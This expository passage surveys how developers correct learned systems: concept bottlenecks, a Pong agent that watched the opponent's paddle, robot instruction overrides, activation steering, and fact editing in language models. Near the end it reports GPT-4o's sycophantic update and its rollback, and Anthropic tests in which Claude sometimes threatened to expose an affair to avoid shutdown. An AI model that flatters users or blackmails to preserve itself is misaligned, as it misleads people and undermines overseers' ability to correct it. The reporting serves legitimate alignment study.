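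Most of the gain from the small increase could have come from such a hint about which class's concepts to look for. When Shi and colleagues removed all the concepts they had not asked the detector about, accuracy rose from 81.9 to 86.5 per cent, although this step used only their choice of questions and none of the detector's answers. As a control, they shuffled the labels among the concepts, and accuracy fell to 81.1 per cent. This confirms that the increases have to go to the right concepts, but it does not rule out the hint as the main source of the gain, because shuffling would also have destroyed the hint.

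Changing the T values is closer to editing a lexicon. The model had mistaken some barber chairs for barbershops, partly because "a customer" had a higher value for "barbershop" than for "barber chair". The researchers traced this difference to the language model they had used to rate how closely each concept relates to each class, and they set the two values equal. In a sample of 100 pictures, this corrected five answers and made two others wrong. The change is easy to read, lasts, and needs no retraining, but two new errors for five corrections is poor locality, and 100 pictures are too few to estimate the effect on the other classes.

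### Removing the opponent from Pong

A developer can also correct a model permanently by removing a concept. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues did this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) with SCoBots, agents that learn to play Atari video games through named concepts. A SCoBot starts from a list of objects with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose moves from these values, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree that people can read.

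In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A SCoBot won easily, but its decision tree showed that it chose moves mainly by comparing its paddle's height with the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball. The correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's was 99.6 per cent, and the image of the ball flickers, so the opponent was the more reliable guide.

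Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Neither the SCoBot nor an ordinary end-to-end agent did any better than an agent that moved at random. Before this test, the end-to-end agent had seemed to play for sensible reasons, because maps of the parts of the screen that influenced its moves highlighted the ball and both paddles. The maps did not show how the agent used them.

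To correct the SCoBot, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which took about eight hours on one graphics card. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible. In the normal game it won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for a SCoBot that still had the opponent on its list and 16.4 for the end-to-end agent. It could no longer aim away from the opponent, but it learned to return the ball at steep angles that made the ball hard to reach.

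The named layer let the researchers see what was wrong and remove the cause by deleting one entry. Seeing the problem may have mattered more than the deletion, since a developer could presumably also correct an end-to-end agent by training it in the version of the game with the invisible opponent. But a developer would only think to do this after suspecting that the agent was watching the wrong paddle.

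Deleting a concept works only if the agent can do without it. In other games, the researchers used the concepts to define extra rewards. In a skiing game, where the player must pass between pairs of flags, they rewarded the agent for being close to the flags, and it learned to stop between them and stay there. They added a reward for speed, and the average score improved from about −23,000 to −6,500, compared with −4,300 for a human player. The reward was readable and easy to edit, but its first version caused a new error the researchers had not foreseen.

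The list of objects in these experiments was also unusually accurate, because a program read it almost perfectly from the game's memory. When the researchers simulated a detector that missed 5 per cent of objects and slightly misplaced the rest, agents with a neural network in place of the decision tree learned about as well as before in all but one game. The list also omits some information that agents need, such as the walls of the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

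### The cost in labels and accuracy

Outside video games, someone usually has to label the concepts. The bird photographs needed about 1.3 million attribute labels (112 for each of 11,788 pictures), and these were so unreliable that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. Labeling was more practical for the knee X-rays, since radiologists assess these features anyway. With these labels, a sequentially trained model using about a quarter of the X-rays matched an end-to-end model trained on all of them.

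Automatic labels take less human work, but they make the concept names less reliable. When people checked the ImageNet labels, they agreed with 91 per cent of those that marked a concept as present. They also checked a sample of cases in which the model had given a high value to a concept outside the true class's list. In 73 per cent of these cases, the concept was visible in the picture, although training had treated it as absent. The vocabulary also depends on chance. When Shi and colleagues generated concepts five times for another set of pictures, any two lists overlapped by only 48 per cent on average. People can read these concepts, but no one chose them individually, so they are human-specified only in a loose sense.

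The loss of accuracy varies widely. The table gives the best concept model in each comparison, and the figures for Galliamov and colleagues include their penalty against leakage.

| Pictures and study | Error without a concept layer (%) | Error with one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, Koh and colleagues | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Birds, Galliamov and colleagues | 8.1 | 22.2 |
| Birds, Shi and colleagues | 15.5 | 25.0 |
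| Animals, Galliamov and colleagues | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Various objects, Galliamov and colleagues | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet, Shi and colleagues | 16.1 | 18.1 |

Concept layers reduce accuracy only slightly on most of these tasks and sometimes not at all, as with the retinal scans. The knee models that used them were slightly more accurate than the end-to-end model. Accuracy falls more on bird classification, probably because many species differ in details that a fixed list of attributes does not cover.

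The small loss of accuracy in Koh and colleagues' bird test may also be misleading, because it belongs to the jointly trained model, with λ set to 0.01. In their independently and sequentially trained models, training for the final answer could not alter the concept predictions, and these models got about 24 per cent of birds wrong. Part of the joint model's advantage may therefore have come from leakage. This would fit the finding that corrections helped the independently trained model more. Adding a concept layer can reduce accuracy more in the models that are easier to correct.

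A concept layer can also prevent errors that nobody has noticed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds in the test images. The end-to-end model had relied on the backgrounds and got 62.7 per cent of birds wrong. The concept models got 48 to 50 per cent wrong, without anyone correcting a value. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appeared in training against many backgrounds, and h was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that this depends on the choice of concepts. The Pong agent's concepts included the opponent's paddle and did not protect the agent in this way.

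## Correcting robots through plans and instructions written in words

Someone who sees a robot reach for the wrong cup can usually say what it should do instead. Whether saying so helps depends on the robot's design. In a modular robot, a perception system builds a map, a planner uses the map to choose a movement, and a controller drives the motors. An end-to-end robot uses one network to turn camera images into motor commands. In a newer design, the network first writes a short instruction, such as "move arm left", and then acts on it.

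The written instruction is a human-specified intermediate representation, but it constrains the output less than phonemes or a tissue map do. Instead of the modular form y = g(z), most robots that write instructions use

y = g(x, z)

where x is the camera image and the task, and z is the instruction. Because g still receives the image, "move arm left" can produce a long sweep in one scene and a small adjustment in another. For the same reason, g can learn to ignore z.

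### Finding a couch in an unfamiliar home

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared modular and end-to-end robots in six homes that were new to the robots. A wheeled robot had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed and stop within a metre of it. It was allowed 200 steps and 20 collisions.

In the modular systems, a vision model labels the objects in each camera image, and a depth camera places them on a floor map with 5-centimetre cells. The classical version heads for the nearest unexplored area. In the learned version, a network trained in simulated homes uses the map to choose a likely location for the object. In both, an ordinary path planner then computes the steps. The end-to-end network takes the camera image, the depth image and the object labels, and outputs the next step directly.

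| System | Success in simulation (%) | Success in real homes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, learned exploration | 81 | 90 |
| Modular, classical exploration | 78 | 80 |
| End-to-end, the version used in the homes | 48 | 23 |

Gervet and colleagues report that the end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77 per cent in simulation to 23 per cent in real homes, but these figures come from two different versions. The version that scored 77 per cent did best in simulation, then failed all ten trials in a real test home. The version tested in all six homes had scored 48 per cent in simulation, so it fell by 25 points. Over 60 real trials per system, the two modular systems differed by only six successes, which could be chance, but the end-to-end network was clearly worse than both.

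The main cause was that simulated images look different from real ones, whereas a floor map looks much the same in both. A labelling model trained on simulated images scored 0.45 out of 1 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. In the modular systems, the team could switch to a labelling model trained on real photographs without changing the exploration network. The end-to-end network depended on the labelling model it had trained with, so changing that model required retraining the whole network. With labels from the model trained on real photographs, the end-to-end network succeeded in one of ten trials in the test home. It succeeded in three when the team also used a simpler training method.

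The map also made the remaining errors easy to diagnose. Five of the learned modular system's six failures came from the depth camera. Reflections in mirrors caused depth errors, and noise could make an open doorway look blocked. An engineer can see the blocked doorway on the map and add a filter that removes stray obstacles.

The map has a layer for each of the six kinds of object, so the robot can't look for a mug until someone adds a layer for mugs. The networks in the comparison were also trained in simulation. The robot arms in the next experiments learned from real demonstrations, which avoids the gap between simulated and real images.

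### Overriding "move arm forward"

A *vision-language-action model* is a network trained first on images and text from the internet and then on recordings of robots, so that it can turn an image and a written task into movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 does this in one step. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) added a layer of short phrases, which they call language motions.

RT-H queries the same network twice. The first query contains an image and a task, such as "close the pistachio jar", and the network outputs a phrase such as "move arm forward". The second query adds this phrase to the image and the task, and the network outputs numbers for the change in the arm's position, its rotation and the gripper. RT-H saves time by predicting each phrase one step ahead, so that both queries can run at once.

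A program wrote the phrases for the 100,000 training demonstrations. It took the robot's movements at each moment, dropped any below a threshold, and named the rest from largest to smallest. For example, if the arm moved 3 centimetres forward, 1 to the left and barely upwards, the label would be "move arm forward and left". This produced more than 2,500 different phrases.

To correct the robot, an operator presses a key and types a phrase or uses a shortcut for a common one. This phrase replaces the network's own in the second query, and the robot carries it out in a way that suits the scene. At regular intervals, the operator can enter a new phrase, keep the current one or hand control back. The screen can also show the network's predicted phrase, so the operator can sometimes step in before the arm makes a mistake.

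The robot succeeded almost every time on eight difficult tasks when an operator corrected its phrases, compared with 40 per cent of the time on its own. Correcting the phrases could therefore fix most failures, because most came from choosing the wrong phrase and the network could usually carry out the right one.

### Training on the overrides

An override lasts only as long as the operator maintains it. To make the corrections permanent, Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successful corrected attempts at each of the eight tasks. They trained the network to answer the first query for each image with the operator's phrase. They did not train it on the arm movements from these attempts, because it could already carry out the phrases.

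Both queries use the same parameters, so training on one could still have made the network worse at the other. The team therefore mixed the corrections with the original data. Corrections made up only 4 per cent of the mixture, but there were so few of them that the network was trained on each one about 50 times as often as on an ordinary demonstration.

For comparison, the researchers corrected RT-2 by taking over the arm remotely, also for 30 attempts per task, and training the model on the resulting movements.

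| Model and training data | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, corrected phrases | 40 | 63 |
| RT-H, corrected phrases and the movements that followed | 40 | 49 |
| RT-2, remote-controlled movements | 25 | 13 |

Each figure comes from 80 trials. RT-2 probably got worse because the operators' movements differed too much from those in its original data and were too few. More data or further rounds of correction might have helped. In RT-H the robot itself made the movements, so the corrections stayed close to what it already did. But training it on those movements as well as the corrections taught it to repeat the movements' weaknesses, such as barely moving after it gripped the jar's lid.

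The phrase corrections made the robot worse at one of the eight tasks, putting a packet of oatmeal in a bowl. It often gripped the packet and then kept predicting "close gripper", probably because the operators had used that phrase too often in their corrections. The repeated phrase made the fault easy to see, and Belkhale and colleagues suggest "move arm up" as the next correction. They compared the models only on the eight corrected tasks, so the results don't show whether the robot got worse at anything else.

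The layer also improved the robot before anyone corrected it, with a success rate of 40 per cent compared with RT-2's 25 per cent. Replacing each phrase with an arbitrary number removed much of this gain. The network seems to have benefited from the similarity between phrases such as "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left", which arbitrary numbers don't show.

### Spoken corrections and edited plans

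RT-H's phrases describe only directions, rotations and the gripper, whereas in *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), people could say things like "use the sponge to open the bag wider" to a two-armed robot. One network chooses an instruction every four seconds, and a second network turns that instruction and the camera images into joint positions. If someone says "stop" and gives a correction, the second network follows the spoken words instead of the first network's instruction. The system saves the words with the images, starting two seconds earlier to allow for the person's reaction time. The researchers later train only the first network on these examples.

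One task was to pack a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag. The robot packed one item in 65 per cent of trials, two in 20 per cent and never all three. Live spoken corrections raised these rates by 25 to 50 percentage points, depending on the stage. After the robot was trained on the corrections, its success rates without live help were 20 to 45 points higher than at first. On two other tasks, making trail mix and cleaning a plate, training raised success by 15 to 25 points.

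The second network stays fixed, so corrections can neither damage its skills nor add new ones. It must already understand a correction such as "move a bit to the left" for that correction to work. Shi and colleagues therefore watched the robot fail, noted which corrections they would have liked to give, and recorded remote-controlled demonstrations of them. Even with live corrections, the robot was far from perfect and not much better than after training. The researchers conclude that further gains have to come from improving the second network.

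Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a robot to write out the task, a plan, the current step, the next movement, and the positions of its gripper and the objects in the image before it moves. In one case, a robot told to pick up a screwdriver reached for a hammer, and its text showed that it had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver.

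In the correction test, a person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's text to fit the remark, and the robot used the new text for five steps. On the hardest tasks, the success rate rose from 32 to 80 per cent. Two models that did not write out their reasoning gained less from the same kind of remark added to their instructions. A correction helped only with the attempt in which it was given.

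Even without human help, writing the text raised the robot's success rate from 44 to 66 per cent in its usual camera view. But it took 350 tokens (pieces of text) per step, compared with 7 for the movement alone. In a small test, reusing parts of the text for several steps made the robot about 24 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy.

### Speed, timing and force

A phrase such as "move arm forward" doesn't specify the arm's speed or exact direction. The network infers both from the image, and the operator can't change them directly. If the arm carries a packet past the bowl in response to "move arm left", the operator has to send it back with another phrase, which can be slower than steering the arm by remote control. More detailed phrases, such as "move arm forward slowly", would give the operator more control but would be harder for the network to predict.

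Timing is also a problem. The bag-packing robot's recorded joint positions change 50 times a second, so one four-second instruction covers about 200 of them. The bag's opening leaves about 2 millimetres to spare around the tape holder. A person can tell the robot to wiggle the holder, but can't describe each small movement in time to guide it in.

Contact force is even harder to put into words. RT-H's labels come from how the arm moved, and an arm pressing on a lid may not move at all, so the labels have no phrase for "press harder". Engineers could add one by recording force during training, but they would have to choose useful levels of force and collect examples of each.

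### When the robot ignores the words

Robots sometimes fail to follow clear, correct instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same kind of model trained with instructions. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the images alone usually showed what to do, so a model could score well without learning to use the words.

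*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six models by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for a different object. Two models went to the originally requested object's place in every trial, and a third did so in 167 of 200. The other three usually went to the right place. But when the researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another, only one model reached the requested object, in 42 of 200 trials. The other five closed their grippers at the object's old position in 796 of 800 trials. These five had apparently learned to connect the object's name with a position on the table.

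A correction such as "no, the other cup" would send such a robot to wherever that cup usually stood in training. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar fault in GR00T-N1.6, which had learned to respond to "red" by moving down. It followed instructions about position every time but instructions about colour only 5 per cent of the time when the layout conflicted with its training.

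A robot's written reasoning can also have little effect on its actions. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a separate model that estimates, as a robot writes its reasoning, whether that reasoning will turn out correct. If the estimate is low, the method increases the probability of more promising next words. In DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, this raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but success over 1,509 simulated trials hardly changed. In a driving model, better reasoning did reduce collisions.

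However, DeepThinkVLA does not always ignore its text. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave it instructions that named the wrong objects. Inserting correct reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, leaving it 38 points below its rate with correct instructions. All ten tasks in that test used the same scene, so only the inserted text identified the right goal. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was already right, and the images could show whether the gripper held anything. A text correction seems to matter most when it supplies information that the network can't get elsewhere.

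One remedy is to give the network that controls the arm less information. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a separate model reads the task and writes commands, which are the only text the controlling network receives. That network still sees the images, but it can no longer use the task's wording as a shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) instead changes the training so that visual clues to the task are less useful. *Do What You Say* (2025) works while the robot is running, by choosing from several possible movements one that matches the written plan. This makes an edited plan more likely to have an effect, but only if the network proposes at least one suitable movement.

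### Changing speed inside the network

Researchers can also change the network's activations instead of the words, as others have done in driving models. One reason to do this comes from *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), in which simple tests on the activations recovered the connection between words and objects more than 99 per cent of the time. The fault therefore lay in how the network used this information to produce movements.

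Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with the part of each layer whose output is a weighted sum,

output = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, and fᵢ(x) is its weight for the current input. The researchers could see which words each wᵢ made more likely, even though the model outputs only movements. For example, they picked 10 or 20 wᵢ whose words concerned slowness and replaced their weights fᵢ(x) with a constant. This needs no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

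In simulation, strengthening the "fast" group made the arm move about 28 per cent further on average than strengthening the "slow" group. The researchers then tested a real arm, trained on demonstrations at different heights and speeds without labelling the differences. Strengthening the "low" group lowered the arm's path more than adding "low" to the instruction did, and strengthening the "slow" group shortened its predicted steps more than adding "slow" did. The "high" and "fast" groups had little effect. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the computer recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show how a whole task would go at the slower speed.

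Häon and colleagues warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the meaning of a wᵢ can change between models and tasks. Engineers would therefore have to test a correction again after retraining the robot. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes choosing the change from measured behaviour instead of words. A simple formula first estimates a quantity, such as how far the arm will move, from a layer's activations v:

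r = aᵀv + b

To change the estimate from r to a target r\*, the smallest addition to v is

(r\* − r) a / (aᵀa)

Suppose a = (3, 4), r = 10 centimetres and r\* = 5 centimetres. The addition is then (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the estimate by 5 centimetres. This lets an engineer set a distance, which the instruction "move arm forward" does not specify. But the arm will move 5 centimetres only if later layers use this direction in the activations as the formula assumes, and the addition may also affect other movements.

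### Helix 02 and the code it replaced

In January 2026 the robot maker Figure announced Helix 02, which controls a whole humanoid robot through three learned layers. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 2 interprets the scene and spoken or written requests, then sends System 1 latents, which are lists of numbers with learned meanings. System 1 uses these and data from the cameras and touch sensors to set targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. It is a small network trained in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++.

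Figure made the change because walking and handling objects affect each other. Lifting a plate shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. Older robots switched between separate controllers for walking and reaching, which was slow and unreliable. Figure demonstrated Helix 02 on tasks for which written instructions leave out most of what matters. In one demonstration, it unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help, and closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. In others, it picked out a single pill and pushed 5 millilitres from a syringe, using fingertip sensors that can detect a force equal to the weight of 3 grams.

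The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure AI did not give error rates or say how many attempts the film took. It is also unclear how the robot would perform in a different kitchen.

Figure's announcement doesn't explain how its engineers correct mistakes. If a robot running on the old code had caught its foot on a rug, an engineer might have found and changed the line that set how high to lift the foot, though in 109,504 lines of code the change could have caused a problem elsewhere. With System 0, engineers would probably add rugs to the simulation, retrain the network and check that the robot can still crouch, turn and carry things. If System 1 has adapted to the old System 0, it may need retraining too.

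People can still read the joint targets that System 1 sends to System 0. An engineer could limit the angle of a knee, for example, but nobody could correct a movement by typing new targets 200 times a second. System 2's latents contain no words to edit, so a user has to correct the robot with a new request. A request such as "Hold the plate lower" will help only if Systems 2 and 1 have already learned to act on it.

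## Changing one fact or habit in a language model

A large language model turns text into more text, and nobody specified what its intermediate layers represent. Speech recognisers and driving systems once had intermediate layers that engineers specified, but a language model never had an entry for France or a setting for politeness. If a chatbot names the wrong capital or flatters its users, the developer has no such entry or setting to change and has to correct it another way.

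Write s for the developer's standing instructions, x for the user's message and θ for the trained parameters. The reply is then

y = f(s, x; θ)

A developer can add text to the input, check the reply before the user sees it, or change the parameters through further training or weight editing.

### Instructions and facts in the prompt

Developers call s the *system prompt*. Adding a sentence such as "don't praise an idea unless the user asks for an opinion" takes a minute, and deleting it restores the old behaviour. But the sentence applies to every conversation, including one in which a nervous student wants encouragement. The model may also fail to follow it, as some robots failed to follow clear instructions.

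Correcting facts requires a different method, because a developer can't put thousands of corrections in every prompt. In *retrieval*, the developer keeps the corrections as text in a separate store, and a search program adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer when someone asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The developer stores the line "Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola", and the program adds it to the prompt when a question is about Stern.

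The store is much like a pronunciation lexicon, since people can read, change and delete each line. But a language model can still answer from its parameters instead of the stored line. Even so, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that a simple retrieval system called SCR corrected facts better than every parameter-changing method they tested. The drawback is slower replies, because the system has to search the store and the model has to process more text.

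### Filters on the reply

A filter is a program that checks each reply and can block it, change it or ask the model for another. The simplest kind replaces one piece of text with another, like the search-and-replace correction of "Lodea" to "Lottia" in dictation. This works less well for facts. After a change of prime minister, replacing the old name with the new one would correct some replies but make others about the previous government false.

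Flattery has no fixed wording, so a filter for it would need a second model to judge each reply. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is badly flattering, and the second model catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the others. In a million replies, it would block 900 bad ones and 9,990 good ones. Blocking that many good replies might be acceptable to stop instructions for making nerve gas, but probably not to stop excessive praise. The filter also can't replace the bad replies it blocks with better ones, a limit it shares with Waymo's check on planned paths.

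### Editing a fact in the parameters

Researchers developed weight editing to change facts in language models and later adapted it to synthetic voices. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that ROME (2022) treats part of a layer as a memory that returns a stored output for each key, and changes one association in it. MEMIT (2023) spreads the changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

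These methods and their rivals succeeded about 96 per cent of the time in the tests then in use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested them on models' actual errors, using 19,249 questions from three existing collections. When a model got a question wrong, they edited in the right answer and asked again. With Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, six methods corrected an average of 38.5 per cent of the wrong answers. ROME corrected 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2 per cent.

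The questions were only slightly harder than those in earlier tests, and most of the difference in results came from the scoring. Across three models, the same edits tested on the same questions scored 95.6 per cent under the old rules and 38.9 per cent under realistic ones. The old tests fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it replied, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones. They also cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating it, but the old rules would have cut the reply off before the repetition.

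Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the cut-off separately. When they asked Llama-3-8b the bare question after a ROME edit, 95.4 per cent of its replies were right if cut off at the length of the correct answer, but only 47.8 per cent were right if the model continued until it stopped on its own. Some of these failures are less serious than the score suggests, since a reader could still find Röntgen's name in the reply. In others, the model gave the right answer and then added something false.

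### Damage after many edits

A single edit did little harm to unrelated answers in these models. But a company that corrects facts as users report them will make many edits, so Yang and colleagues made 1,000 in sequence. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b under realistic scoring. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE store the new facts in added memory modules.

| Method | Edited questions answered correctly (%) | Unrelated answers unchanged (%) |
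|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| WISE | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 2.2 | 100 |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GRACE has perfect locality here only because it hardly changes anything, including the answers it is supposed to correct. Across all three models, the methods averaged 9.3 per cent on the edited questions, or below 3 per cent excluding FT-M.

Later edits also damaged earlier ones. When the researchers used MEMIT to enter 100 facts in five batches of 20, the model soon lost many of the facts from the first batch. MEMIT did best when it entered all 1,000 facts at once, but no method got more than 30 per cent of them right in the batch tests. Entering everything at once is also impractical if errors are found one at a time. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), previous studies found the damage noticeable after only about ten edits.

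Ren and colleagues propose an explanation. Some directions in a layer's activations carry very little signal when the model processes ordinary text, so even a small edit can disturb them a great deal. What matters is

relative change = change caused by the edit / usual size of the signal

If a signal's usual size is 0.01 and an edit adds 0.02, the relative change is 2, but if the usual size is 10, the same edit makes a relative change of only 0.002. A hundred such edits, all pushing the weak signal the same way, would change it by 200 times its usual size. In the researchers' ROME tests, accuracy fell as these distortions grew. But making more edits could have separately increased the distortions and lowered accuracy, so this is weak evidence that the distortions caused the errors. The researchers call the theory a hypothesis.

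AlphaEdit, which uses the same kind of null-space constraint as SonoEdit, keeps working through much longer sequences of edits. After a full sequence of edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 69.5 per cent of the questions the edits targeted and 55.5 per cent of reworded versions. In a model trained to reason, 100 ROME edits reduced accuracy on mathematics almost to zero, while 100 AlphaEdit edits had little effect on it.

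Other work from 2026 brings smaller improvements. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* presents RoSE, a method for making several edits about the same subject. RoSE scored 64.9 per cent overall after 40 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its score fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 edits to 59.2 per cent after 40. *Golden Layers* reports a better way to choose which layer to edit, with an average gain of 7.9 per cent over one existing method after ten edits. These methods might be good enough for a few dozen corrections, but probably not for the number that would build up over years.

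### Facts that follow from the edited fact

A fact usually implies other facts, unlike the pronunciation of a name. If Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, then Coppola was married to Stern, and Coppola's mother was Stern's mother-in-law. Editing one fact in a model should therefore also change the facts that depend on it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes *ripple effects* and introduces a test for them, RippleEdits. Prominent editing methods often failed to change the implied facts.

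A targeted correction is hard to specify because it has to change every answer that depends on the edited fact and leave unrelated answers alone, but the edit doesn't list the dependent answers. A person could enter each implied fact as a separate edit, but they would have to think of each one first, and every extra edit damages the model further.

Ren and colleagues included implied facts in their tests. The next table shows the percentages of correct answers they measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers.

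| Correction | Edited questions | Same questions reworded | Implied facts | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| ROME, edits in sequence | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit, one edit at a time | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| AlphaEdit, edits in sequence | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR, facts added in sequence | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

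Ren and colleagues define their score for unrelated questions as the share of answers that stay the same. By that definition the unedited model would score 100, but it scores only 15.5, so the figures must give the share of correct answers. On that reading, AlphaEdit lost about half of the model's correct answers to unrelated questions, which is bad but much better than a locality score of 8 per cent would suggest. It also barely improved the model's answers about implied facts, from 4.4 per cent correct before any edit to 7.6 per cent after.

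A single ROME edit seriously damaged this model, although Yang and colleagues had found little damage after single edits to other models. Part of the difficulty is that a reasoning model writes a lot of text before answering. Ren and colleagues found that the model often restated the old fact in this text and then based its answer on it.

Retrieval did better on implied facts because the model could use the stored sentence in its reasoning, but more than half of its answers were still wrong. The models in both studies had at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at working out what a stored fact implies, which would increase retrieval's advantage.

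### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

A habit such as flattery can't be reduced to one subject and one answer, so weight editing of this kind does not apply to it. OpenAI had to correct such a habit in April 2025 in GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them towards impulsive actions.

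Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it expected to remove much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI spent roughly half of that time releasing the update and discovering that it had gone wrong.

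OpenAI does not explicitly say why it reversed the whole update, but its account suggests it did so because the problem came from a combination of changes. These included better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users tend to approve of agreeable replies.

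By then, training had combined the effects of all these changes in one set of parameters. OpenAI already had a version without the new fault, while removing only the effect of the ratings would have meant training and testing another version without knowing whether the ratings were the only cause.

The reversal removed all the extra flattery along with whatever the update had improved. It could not make the model less flattering than before the update. Waymo had been able to keep its new predictor and add one condition for school buses, but OpenAI could add such a condition only as sentences in the system prompt.

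The fault had also been hard to detect. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

Going back to an older version of a model can't fix a fault that every version has. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, reported that Claude and other companies' models sometimes acted in seriously harmful ways in fictional test scenarios. In one test, Claude learned that the employee about to shut it down was having an affair, and it sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

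Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first tried the obvious correction. They had Claude generate many similar dilemmas, selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing harmful, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average misbehaviour rate across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

The researchers then improved the replies by telling the model, during transcript generation, to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules. The replies tended to discuss the ethics of the situation as well as avoid the harmful action. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the trained model had to behave well without them.

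In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma, and the assistant only gave advice.

| Training examples | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Dilemmas like the tests, harmless actions | about 30 | 15 |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with reasons | about 30 | about 3 |
| More dilemmas like the tests, with reasons | about 85 | about 1 |
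| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The advice examples also had more effect outside those tests. In Anthropic's automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best on an older version of the audit.

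Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Its training included dilemmas like the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction like this can be worse than it looks, because most of the problem remains and the test that used to reveal it no longer does.

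The advice examples differed from the others in quality as well as subject. Claude had rewritten every reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. Changing the subject was therefore not enough, and the quality of the reasoning in the replies seems to have mattered more.

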